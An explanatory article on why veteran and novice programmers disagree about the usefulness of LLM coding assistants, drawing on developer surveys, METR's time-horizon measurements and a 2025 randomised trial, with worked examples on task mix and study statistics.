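# Why experienced and novice programmers disagree about the usefulness of LLM coding assistants

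## What coding assistants do, and what "experienced" and "useful" mean

An LLM coding assistant is software that writes, changes or explains computer code using a large language model (LLM), a program that learns statistical patterns from text and uses them to continue new text. Programmers began using these assistants in large numbers in 2022 and have disagreed about them ever since, partly along lines of experience. Programmers with decades in the trade and those in their first years often give different accounts of how much the same product helps them. Part of this disagreement is about facts, which studies can settle, and part comes from ambiguous terms. Since 2022, "coding assistant" has covered three different kinds of tool, and "experienced" and "useful" each have several meanings that people easily confuse.

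### How a language model produces code

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, including a great deal of code published on the web. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that really came next. The weights come to capture regularities such as how a Python loop usually ends, which arguments a popular library's functions take, or what tends to fix a common error message. Developers of recent models add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Code suits reinforcement learning well because a computer can often check automatically whether a program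 works.

The model's training is normally over and its weights fixed by the time a programmer uses the tool. The model receives text, called its context, which may include the programmer's request, the open file, documentation and earlier messages. It computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks a token and adds it to the context. This repeats until the code is complete.

The model can draw only on its weights and the context. A company's private code is usually absent from the training data, so it has to be supplied in the context. An unwritten rule that only three colleagues know is in neither the weights nor the context. A probable continuation may also be wrong. A call to a function that does not exist can look exactly like the calls around it, so a person or a tool has to read or run the code to find the error.

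### Three generations of tools

The first coding assistants were autocomplete tools. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, opened a preview of its Copilot in June 2021 and put it on general sale a year later. As the programmer types, the tool suggests the rest of the line or the next few lines in grey, and the programmer can accept the suggestion with one keypress. The programmer still decides what to build and how to divide it up, and checking the suggestions means reading a few lines at a time, many times an hour.

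Chat tools spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The programmer describes a problem in ordinary language, pastes in whatever code seems relevant, and gets back a function or an explanation. The programmer has to choose the context, fit the answer into the project, run it, and paste back the error message if it fails. Chat tools remained in use after newer tools arrived. *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (Felder, Eisenreich and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 109 software engineers, mostly in Germany, between April and August 2025, found that ChatGPT was more widely used than Copilot.

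The third generation is the coding agent, which became established in late 2024 and early 2025 according to *Agents on a leash*, a survey report from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. An agent is a language model inside a second program that turns the model's output into actions, such as searching the project's files, editing them, and running the tests. The result of each action goes back into the context, and the model then produces the next step. An agent can therefore collect some of its own context and get evidence about whether the code runs. The programmer states a goal, decides what the agent may touch, and then judges a finished change that may span twenty files, often in the form of a pull request (a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reads before it is accepted). One respondent to the German survey said of this new job that AI-generated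 code "must now be understood, reviewed, and tested". Most agent users supervise the work to some degree; in April 2026, 63% of Stack Overflow's respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own.

The same product name can refer to different kinds of tool over time. Copilot was an autocomplete tool in 2022, but by 2026 respondents to the Stack Overflow survey ranked it among the agents they used most, so a finding about "Copilot users" is hard to interpret without a date.

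### What agents could finish in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by their time horizon. It times skilled professionals on more than a hundred software tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 50% time horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. By March 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. In May, METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

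In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark of longer tasks that the research institute Epoch AI built with METR, an agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, for $251, and the result passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The original code was probably in the model's training data, but memorisation does not seem to be the main reason it succeeded, since agents also rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised.

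Success rates are lower on everyday work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents finished 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, without human intervention, up from 23% and 13% in March. The kind of task mattered at least as much as its length. The estimate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a model to its users.

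In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compares such data with the benchmarks. He calculates that, at a stricter standard of 80% success, extrapolation from benchmarks gave a horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's own work. The comparison is a fair warning against equating benchmark hours with hours of office work, but it probably overstates how quickly agents fail as tasks get longer. If agents succeed 80% of the time at 12 minutes and still 35% of the time at four to eight hours, length alone cannot explain most of the failures. Many are presumably due to vague requests and missing background, which benchmark designers take care to exclude.

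The same gap appears in tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. So in late 2026 an agent could complete weeks of well-specified, checkable programming and still fall short on a loosely described job that takes an afternoon. Programmers who do different amounts of each kind of work will therefore report different experiences, whatever their age.

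### Four meanings of "experienced"

When programmers call a colleague "senior," they may mean years spent programming, job rank, familiarity with the particular codebase, or practice with AI tools. The same person can have a lot of one and little of another, as the hypothetical case of a programmer named Marta illustrates.

In January 2026, Marta has been programming for 22 years and is a principal engineer at a hospital equipment maker. She wrote much of its control software, and the firm forbids outside AI services. In February she moves to a payments company, which hires her at a middle grade because she has never worked in finance. She knows none of its code, and her new team uses coding agents all day. Within a month, her rank has dropped, her familiarity with the code she works on has gone from nearly complete to none, and she has begun to gain practice with AI tools, but her years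 of programming have stayed the same.

A researcher who sorts people by years of experience will put both Martas in the same group. Felder and colleagues, for instance, count 15 years or more as senior, 5 to 15 as mid-level and 0 to 3 as junior (the published bands leave a gap between three and five). They recorded job role separately, which many accounts of "seniors" do not do. Stack Overflow's agent survey breaks its answers down by job title, so it groups a full-stack developer who has two years of experience with one who has twenty.

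Familiarity is easy to overlook because it depends on both the person and the project. For its time horizons, METR timed professionals who had about five years of relevant experience on average but had no prior familiarity with the projects. METR therefore advises readers to interpret a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, not somebody who already knows the project. An agent that matches Marta's performance in February may therefore still fall short of her performance in January.

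Practice with AI tools varies widely, even within one organisation. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers used agents, the median researcher's model use came to more than $600 a day at list prices, and that of the researcher at the 90th percentile to more than $7,000. Spending measures use, not skill, but people whose use differs more than tenfold have had very different chances to learn which jobs to hand over and how to describe them.

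The four kinds of experience need not affect an assistant's usefulness in the same way. Years of programming may help someone notice a subtle fault. High rank shifts the job toward planning and reading other people's code. Familiarity with the code makes a programmer quick without any tool, which leaves less time to save, while practice with the assistant should increase the gain for anyone. In most workplaces, years, rank and familiarity rise together, so a finding that "seniors gained less" could reflect any of them.

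### Four meanings of "useful"

Speed is how long a given task takes. Output is the amount of work a person completes in a week or a month, which researchers usually count in pull requests, lines of code or finished tasks. Quality covers whether the code is correct and secure, and whether the next person can understand and change it. Value is what the work is worth to the people who use it or pay for it.

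Suppose that by November Marta has learned the payments code, and Tom, in his first year as a programmer, asks an agent to add a report on refunds. He has it working in an afternoon and estimates that it would have taken him three days on his own. Marta reads the change and sees that it duplicates a tax calculation that exists elsewhere in the codebase, so the next change in tax law will need two edits, and somebody is likely to miss one. Tom says the agent was a great help and Marta disagrees, but both are right, because he is judging speed and she is judging quality. Neither is judging the report's value, which would be low if no customer opened it.

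A programmer can also write code much faster without getting much more done. Suppose a programmer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the rest in meetings, planning and review. An assistant that halves the writing time saves 6 hours, or 15% of the week. The programmer could then truthfully say either "I code twice as fast" or "I get slightly more done." OpenAI similarly says of its own researchers that as agents take over some tasks, the tasks that are hard to automate fill more of the working day and limit how fast the work goes. It adds that the amount of code its teams generate is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how closely it tracks research progress.

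Quality also depends on who judges it. METR found that agents' results dropped substantially when it scored the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The same person can also rate an assistant highly on one measure and poorly on another. OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" in interviews, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Yet in a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

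### Reading the studies

The simplest evidence of usefulness is a programmer's own estimate of how much the tool helped. These self-reports are easy to gather but can be wrong, because nobody sees how long the same task would have taken without the tool.

A randomised trial deals with that problem by letting chance decide who gets the assistant, or which tasks a programmer may use it on. With enough people or tasks, the two groups differ on average only in the tool, so a difference in results is an effect of the tool. Without random assignment, the people or tasks in one group can differ systematically from those in the other and distort the results, which is called a selection effect. OpenAI's figures carry this risk, as the company cautioned. Success rates roughly doubled between March and October, but researchers may also have changed the tasks they gave the agents.

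When researchers can't run a trial, they often compare changes over time, a method known as difference-in-differences. If a department gets an assistant and goes from 10 pull requests per programmer per month to 14, while a similar department without one goes from 10 to 12, a before-and-after comparison would attribute all 4 extra pull requests to the tool. Subtracting the second department's increase of 2 leaves an estimated effect of 2. This estimate depends on the assumption that both departments' output would have grown by the same amount without the tool.

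Researchers usually express the uncertainty in such estimates as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the 12-hour figure is far less precise than it looks. When an interval for a gain in speed includes zero, the data are compatible with no gain. Intervals also widen when researchers split a sample into smaller groups, as they must to compare novices with veterans.

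Percentage changes in time and in output have to be converted before they can be compared. In a 2025 METR trial, programmers took 19% longer with an assistant. At that rate, a job that takes 100 minutes without an assistant takes 119 with one. Output per hour is then 1/1.19, or about 0.84, of what it was, a fall of 16%. For output per hour to fall by 19%, the job would have to take 1/0.81 times as long, which is about 23% longer. The gap grows with the size of the effect. An assistant that halves the time for a task doubles the number of tasks per hour, so "50% less time" and "100% more output" describe the same result.

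## What programmers at each level report

Surveys show a modest disagreement between experienced and novice programmers, which varies with the question asked. Programmers with more years of experience tend to trust an assistant's output less, and in early 2026 they were somewhat less likely to use AI every day. But in two industry reports from 2026, high-ranking engineers used coding agents more than their colleagues did and saved about as much time as juniors.

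Most programmers now use AI tools. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of its survey respondents who used them rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. JetBrains (2026), which sells programming software, including AI assistants, reported that 90% of developers regularly used AI tools at work in January 2026. The differences by experience are therefore mostly among users, who differ over how much to rely on the tools and what to use them for.

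### Trust in the output

The largest source is Stack Overflow's annual survey, which received more than 49,000 responses from 177 countries in 2025. That year, 46% of respondents did not trust the accuracy of AI output, up from 31% a year earlier (Stack Overflow, *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low*, 2025). Only 31% were using agents, so most of these opinions concerned autocomplete and chat tools.

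In 2025, 20% of experienced respondents highly distrusted AI output and 2.6% highly trusted it, according to ShiftMag, an online magazine for developers. Their rate of high trust was close to the 3% among all respondents. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* describes the divide as growing with experience but gives no matching figure for novices, so it is unclear how much more common strong distrust was among veterans than among beginners.

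In the same survey, however, 61% of professional developers felt positive about AI tools, compared with 53% of beginners, The Decoder also reports. These findings are compatible because trusting a tool's accuracy and being glad to have it are different attitudes. Marta, the veteran in the earlier example, might distrust every tax calculation an agent writes and still be happy to let it draft her tests. Tom, the first-year programmer, might accept its code but worry that he is learning too little. "Professional" is also only a rough proxy for "experienced", since it includes people in their first job.

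Trust also varies by country, which further complicates the comparison. In 2025, 56% of respondents in India trusted AI tools highly or somewhat, compared with 22% in Germany. If respondents in one country have fewer years of experience on average than those in another, a comparison of all novices with all experienced programmers will partly reflect that difference between countries. A fair test would compare novices and experienced programmers within the same country, and preferably in the same kind of job.

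The respondents are also self-selected. Our World in Data, which republishes some of the survey's results, cautions that the sample is not random and that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. Experienced programmers who still visit the site every day for human-written answers may be warier of AI than those who have stopped. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells access to programming knowledge that people have written and checked, and offers it as a remedy for unreliable AI output.

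Stack Overflow followed up in February 2026 with a smaller "pulse" survey of almost 900 users, designed with OpenAI. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* reports that experienced developers typically show the highest rate of distrust, and that in 2025, 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users. Since experienced developers use AI less often, some of their distrust might simply go with lighter use.

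A rough calculation suggests that frequency of use explains little of any difference in trust between the two groups. In the pulse survey, 68% of early-career and 56% of experienced developers used AI daily. Suppose that everyone else used it weekly and that the 2025 trust rates for daily and weekly users applied at every level of experience. About 43% of the early-career group and 41% of the experienced group would then trust AI, so a gap of more than two points would need another cause. It is also unclear whether use builds trust or people who trust the tools use them more.

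### The new trust question of 2026

Stack Overflow changed its question about trust in AI between its 2025 and 2026 surveys, so the results are not directly comparable. *Developer Survey 2026*, published in October 2026, puts the share of respondents with "some level of trust" in AI output at more than 87%, against 31% the year before. The 2025 survey asked how far respondents trusted the accuracy of AI output, on a scale from high trust to high distrust. The 2026 survey asked how much they trusted the output of AI tools or agents as part of their workflow, and most of the answer options described conditions under which a person might trust it.

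| Answer in 2026 (14,304 respondents) | Share | Counted as trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% | Yes |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% | Yes |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% | Yes |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% | No |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% | Yes |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% | No |

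The four answers that count as trust add up to 87.2%. Marta could have contributed to the increase without changing her mind. If she thinks agents often make mistakes but uses them where a test will catch an error, she would probably have ticked "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026 the first answer in the table describes her exactly, and Stack Overflow counts that answer as trust.

By a stricter count, trust appears to have fallen rather than risen since 2025. Only the two answers about "many tasks" express trust without limiting it to easily checked or low-risk work, and together they come to 23%. Neither comparison is sound, because nobody knows how the 2025 respondents would have answered the 2026 question. The 2025 figure is also uncertain. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives it as 29%, while ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) quotes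 33% from the survey's own AI section. The company may have counted different groups of respondents, but the discrepancy is small compared with the effect of the new wording.

Favourability is a better guide to the trend, since the answer options still run from very favourable to very unfavourable. It fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025 and was 62% in 2026, which suggests opinion had roughly levelled off. The comparison is still loose, because fewer than half of the 2026 participants answered the question (14,428 of 30,903) and the tools had changed. By then, 66% of AI users used coding agents, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Among daily users, 71% were favourable.

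Stack Overflow published these results for respondents as a whole, and as of October it had not released the full data set that others could use to break them down by experience. The 2026 survey therefore cannot yet show whether veterans and novices have moved closer together. The most common answer, given by 48% of programmers, was that they trust output they can easily verify. This suggests that trust depends partly on how easily a given person can verify the output, which is unlikely to be the same for Tom as for Marta.

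### How often each group uses AI

In 2024, experienced developers had tried about as many AI tools as novices had. Zakharov, Koshchenko and Sergeyuk (2025), in *From Teacher to Colleague*, analysed a survey that their employer, JetBrains, ran in May and June 2024. Among 8,073 developers, the correlation between experience and the number of AI tools tried was −0.005, which is effectively zero. Experienced developers had also heard of about as many tools as novices had. But someone who tries five assistants and abandons them all scores higher on this measure than someone who uses one assistant all day, so it is a poor guide to regular use.

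In Stack Overflow's pulse survey of February 2026, 68% of early-career developers reported daily use, compared with 59% of mid-career and 56% of experienced developers. The company did not give the size of each group, but early-career respondents must have been a small minority, because the overall figure of 58% was so close to that of the experienced group. If there were 150 of them, the 95% margin of error on their 68% would be between seven and eight points. The 12-point gap between early-career and experienced developers is probably too large to be chance, but the three-point gap between mid-career and experienced developers could easily be due to chance.

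Among the same respondents, 36% of early-career and 39% of mid-career developers turn to AI first when they need to learn something. Experienced developers divide almost evenly between technical documentation (30%) and AI (29%). The share starting with AI therefore doesn't fall steadily with experience. Only 1% of respondents rely on AI alone, and 58% use it together with documentation.

The Pragmatic Engineer, a subscription newsletter for software engineers, found a different ranking when it surveyed its readers in early 2026. In *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026), 55% of 906 respondents regularly used agents. Regular use was most common among "staff+" engineers, who hold the technical ranks above senior engineer, at 63%, compared with 46% among team leads and engineering managers. The newsletter's author wonders whether the most experienced engineers are also the most curious.

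The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. Stack Overflow grouped respondents by career stage and asked about any AI tool, while the newsletter grouped them by rank and asked about agents. The newsletter's median respondent had 11 to 15 years of experience, so its survey mostly compares experienced people in different jobs and includes few novices. Staff engineers often spend the day on large changes that are worth handing to an agent, while managers who write little code have less to hand over. People who pay for a newsletter about their profession are also likely to be keener than average to keep up with new tools. The newsletter's results rule out the idea that the most senior engineers refuse to use agents, but they don't show whether a staff engineer benefits more than a first-year programmer would.

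The newsletter also reports that people who feel positive about AI are much more likely to use agents, and its author asks which causes which. Someone who tried an autocomplete tool in 2022, disliked it and never tried an agent could have a sincere opinion about a kind of product that has since changed. None of these surveys shows whether such people are more common among veterans, but if they are, part of the disagreement is about different tools.

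### Teacher or junior colleague

Experienced and novice programmers may want different things from an assistant even when they use it equally often. In the 2024 JetBrains survey, 3,380 developers chose from a list of roles that AI tools might play in their work. Zakharov and colleagues found that less experienced developers were more likely to choose "teacher", while more experienced ones were more likely to choose "junior colleague", "content generator" or none of the roles offered.

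The researchers report these differences as odds ratios. If 20% of a group choose "teacher", the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. For each step up the experience scale (presumably a band of several years), the odds of choosing "teacher" were 0.883 times as high. One step would therefore lower the odds from 0.25 to 0.22 and the share from 20% to about 18%, and four steps would lower the share to 13%. The ratio was 1.17 for "junior colleague" and 1.38 for "none of the above". If 3% of the least experienced group saw no role for AI, about 10% would do so four steps up. The starting shares are invented for illustration, but the ratios are measured, and they describe groups that overlap heavily. Ten of the thirteen named roles, including "assistant", "copilot" and "problem solver", showed no reliable connection with experience.

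The role people chose still reflects what they expect from the tool. They expect a teacher to know more than they do, and they expect to check a junior colleague's work. The same answer can therefore please a novice, who learns a new technique from it, and leave a veteran indifferent because it contains nothing new. Some of the veterans who chose "none of the above" may see no use for the tools, as Zakharov and colleagues suggest, though others may just have disliked the options. The survey also predates the spread of agents. "Junior colleague" was an unusual description for a program that mostly completed lines and answered questions, but it better fits an agent that can finish a code change on its own.

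In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (November 2026), programmers rated their activities and experience of programming twice, once for working with AI and once for working without it. The two ratings differed more among those with at least five years of experience, who had programmed before generative AI tools were available. This points to a difference in what programmers can compare AI with. The experienced group can remember years of programming without it, while recent starters may have done little and have to imagine the alternative.

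A larger change in someone's work doesn't necessarily mean a larger benefit. A veteran could report that AI takes over tedious test-writing and that it also interrupts concentration, and both would count as change. The finding is more consistent with some veterans having strong opinions about AI than with veterans agreeing on whether it is useful, because people who have seen their work change more have more to praise or complain about.

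### Reported help and hours saved

The clearest evidence that novices find the tools more helpful comes from reviews that users wrote unprompted. *"My productivity is boosted, but ..." Demystifying Users' Perception on AI Coding Assistants* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 361 reviews of 32 assistants listed in November 2024 on the marketplace for Visual Studio Code, a code editor. Most of the assistants offered autocomplete, chat or both. The researchers identified 15 reviewers as junior developers, and 14 of them called the assistant helpful. Two of the five experienced reviewers reported limited value, and one of them told anyone "who really knows how to code" to avoid the frustration.

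The contrast is suggestive, but it involves only 20 people. If the fifteenth junior was also dissatisfied, three of the 20 reviews were unfavourable, and chance alone would put at least two of those three among the five experienced reviewers about one time in seven. The reviewers' levels are also known only because they gave some sign of them. A beginner may mention being a beginner to explain why the tool helped, whereas a satisfied expert has little reason to mention twenty years of experience. In the wider sample, 90% of the comments on productivity were positive.

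Figures from DX, a company that sells software for measuring developers' productivity, show almost no difference between ranks in the time saved with AI. *AI Impact Report* (Reock, 2026) drew on data from more than 400 companies for the first quarter of 2026. Junior engineers who used AI daily reported saving 4.9 hours a week, and staff+ engineers who did so reported saving 4.8. Staff+ engineers had saved the most in the previous quarter, and DX presented the change as juniors taking the lead. But the reported gap is only six minutes a week, and because the figures are rounded, the true gap could be anything from almost nothing to nearly twelve minutes. The two figures can reasonably be treated as equal. DX also benefits when companies believe that such differences are worth tracking.

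The comparison covers only daily users, so it doesn't show how many people in each group use AI daily. As an illustration, if the daily-use rates from Stack Overflow's pulse survey applied at these companies and occasional users saved nothing, the average junior would save 3.3 hours a week and the average veteran 2.7. Almost all of that gap of nearly 40 minutes would come from the difference in how many use AI daily. Novices as a group could therefore report more benefit even if a veteran who adopted the same habits would gain just as much. But the veterans who use AI daily may be those whose work suits it, in which case the rest would save less if they started using it daily too.

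Reock reports a larger shift among engineering managers, many of whom have long experience but had stopped writing much code. Those who used AI daily were shipping four times as much code as six months before. A manager who went from one pull request a month to four would fit that figure but still contribute only a small part of the team's code. The figure also doesn't measure the code's value. It does suggest that assistants especially appeal to veterans who know how software should work but no longer have long uninterrupted hours to write it. Reock warns that no company should take the averages as a guide to its own performance, and that time saved by juniors calls for closer attention to quality.

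### Reported speed and reported value

All these accounts depend on people judging what their work would have been like without AI. METR examined such judgements in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The sample included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had been programming for 12 years, but had used AI for programming for only 19 months and agents for only seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

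The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of the work, the median answer was that AI made it only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. This gap would make sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

METR gives an example of how far the two measures can diverge. An academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and works the other 36 hours at the usual speed. Without AI, the same tasks would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the academic can truthfully report a speed-up of 3.9 times. But without AI, the academic would never have built the website and would have spent the 4 hours on something else. The week's value rises by 10%, from 40 units to 44, if the website is worth twice as much as that other work, and doesn't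 rise at all if the two are worth the same.

This matters for comparisons by experience because the two groups may be capable of different tasks. An assistant can let a novice attempt something that would otherwise have taken weeks of study. If Tom is asked how long the job would have taken him alone, he might include the weeks of study and report an enormous speed-up, or he might reply that he would never have tried. Marta can give a firmer estimate for a familiar job, and it will usually be lower. If both report speed-ups, Tom will appear to gain far more, regardless of how much the work is worth to the company.

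METR checked whether respondents' answers were consistent. It asked about value in three ways: how many months last month's work would have taken without AI, how many copies of the respondent without AI the team would have to hire, and what fraction of the value would have remained without AI. Someone whose work would have taken two months should say that about half the value would have remained. Answers to the first and third questions differed noticeably, although the measures of value were moderately correlated. METR removed 10 of 359 respondents for seriously inconsistent data, but about two-thirds gave at least one answer that its checks flagged.

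The very high estimates appear less reliable. Seven respondents estimated a value of at least ten times on two or more measures. METR could inspect public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group it examined. They may have known about METR's 2025 trial, in which programmers overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points, and adjusted their answers accordingly. They may also have overreacted to the trial, or do work that AI helps less. METR weakly favours the first explanation.

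The medians are poor estimates for programmers in general because of how the sample was formed. METR recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's contacts. About 2% of those it emailed responded, and it paid roughly 70% of participants, $200 on average. People with strong views on AI may well have been more willing to finish a long questionnaire. These problems affect the difference between speed and value less, since the same people answered both questions.

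People who used AI more, had more practice with AI tools or worked at startups reported more value from AI. This could be because practice makes the tools more useful, or equally because people stop using tools that do little for them. If novices use agents more, their higher estimates may simply reflect that practice.

There is no good reason to assume that novices and veterans exaggerate their gains by the same proportion, so comparing their self-reports may not show who gains more. Veterans have a better memory of working without AI but may also have stronger feelings about AI, and novices may mistake the relief of getting unstuck for time saved. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about the value employees produce, because they might give less biased answers. Managers see the work of juniors and seniors side by side, but they have their own bias. In the survey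 by The Pragmatic Engineer, leaders were more positive about AI than engineers were.

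## Harder work in familiar code

One explanation of the disagreement is that experienced and novice programmers both describe the tools accurately but use them for different work. Teams tend to give their hardest problems to veterans. Veterans also usually know the code they are changing, so they would finish quickly without help, and an assistant can save them less time. Much of the knowledge that makes them quick isn't written down where a model can read it. On this account, a veteran who calls an assistant useless and a novice who calls it indispensable could soon reverse their opinions if they exchanged work.

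A senior programmer may spend a month redesigning a billing system while a junior colleague adds a button to the settings page. The assistant is likely to do better with the button, because many public projects contain similar ones and a mistake shows up as soon as someone clicks it. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) cites an earlier study in which developers finished tasks in about half the time with generative AI but gained less on complex tasks. That study also found smaller gains among less experienced developers, so task difficulty can't be the only factor.

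Knowing a program well can reduce the time an assistant saves. Someone who has maintained a program for ten years may need five minutes to fix a bug that would take a newcomer an afternoon, most of it spent looking for the right file. An assistant that finds the file in one minute saves the newcomer hours and the veteran almost nothing. One programmer interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a study of GitHub Copilot, estimated that reading makes up 70–80% of the job and writing 10–20%, and saw little benefit for people who "already know where to put the code".

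The same effect can inflate estimates of time saved. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 sessions in which seven of its staff used Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and by these estimates the staff worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit, partly because its staff specialise and would have finished their own tasks sooner than a generic engineer.

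Veterans also rely on tacit knowledge, which they use without having written it down. Suppose the hospital equipment software Marta once maintained contains a two-second pause that looks pointless. She added it because one model of pump restarts slowly, but she never recorded the reason. An agent might remove the pause while tidying the code, and the tests would still pass unless one of them involved that pump. Marta could mention the pump in her request, but only if she thought of it, and a request covering every such case could take longer to write than the code.

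Skycak argues from experience in *An LLM is like a Well-Read, Skilled Junior* that novices often don't realise how much of this background is not public. A novice may therefore think a task is finished when an expert can see that the result doesn't solve the problem. Rare languages and private libraries cause a related difficulty, because models are trained on little public code for them.

A task's difficulty and a programmer's familiarity with the code can vary separately. An assistant may be able to save a veteran a lot of time on a hard task in unfamiliar code, but it can save hardly any on an easy task in familiar code. The explanation applies most clearly to veterans who stay with one codebase for years, and least to contractors who change projects every few months.

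### A worked example

Suppose an assistant cuts the time for routine tasks by 40% and lengthens hard tasks in familiar code by 20%. A novice has 40 hours of work, 32 of them routine. With the assistant, the routine work falls to 19.2 hours and the hard work grows from 8 hours to 9.6, for a total of 28.8 hours, or 28% less. A veteran also has 40 hours of work, but only 10 are routine. The routine work falls to 6 hours and the hard work grows from 30 hours to 36, for a total of 42 hours, or 5% more.

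These numbers are invented, but they show that the task mix alone can produce opposite results from the same tool. Programmers would save time overall if more than a third of their work were routine, and lose time if less than a third were. If a survey asked both people whether the assistant helped, they would honestly give opposite answers.

The veteran would do better to use the assistant only for routine tasks. The week would then take 36 hours, 10% less than the 40 hours it takes without the assistant. A veteran who loses time overall must therefore be using it on some tasks that it slows down, perhaps because those tasks are hard to identify in advance.

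The example also assumes that people keep doing the same tasks. A formula that METR (2026) used to study the productivity of AI researchers relaxes that assumption. It divides work into coding and everything else. If coding took a share *s* of working time before AI, and AI makes coding *g* times as fast, total output grows by the factor

*U* = [*s* · *g*^(σ − 1) + (1 − *s*)]^(1/(σ − 1))

provided that people divide their time as well as possible both before and after. The symbol σ stands for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more code can make up for less of everything else. At σ = 0, the two are needed in fixed proportions, like wheels and frames for bicycles. If coding takes a quarter of the week and becomes ten times as fast, output then rises by a factor of only 1.29. At σ = 2, where people can profitably shift much of their effort into coding, it rises by a factor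 of 3.25.

METR did not know which value suits AI research, so it tried a range. A maintainer working through a list of bug reports is probably closer to the first case, and someone who can choose new projects is closer to the second. In both of its trials of developers, METR fixed the list of tasks before deciding who could use AI on them, so the trials could not capture most of the benefit from switching to different work.

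### METR's early-2025 trial

The most direct evidence about familiar code comes from a randomised trial of tools available between February and June 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of well-known open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers typically had more than a decade of experience, and had contributed to their repository, the shared store of a project's code, for an average of five years. The repositories averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes.

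Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with autocomplete, chat and an early coding agent, and ran it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour and asked them to record their screens.

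Some tasks take minutes and others take hours, so a simple comparison of averages is easily thrown off by a few long ones. The researchers instead fitted the equation

log *T* = *a* + *b* · *AI* + *d* · log *F* + error

where *T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. Including the forecast adjusts for the difficulty of the task. The quantity e^*b* is then the ratio of the time with AI to the time without it, for tasks with the same forecast. It came to 1.19, which means that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, because the tasks that chance assigned to AI were slightly harder.

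Before the coin flips, the developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they still estimated that AI had cut it by 20%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they predicted 76 minutes with it and later estimated about 80, but needed 119. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting an average reduction of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

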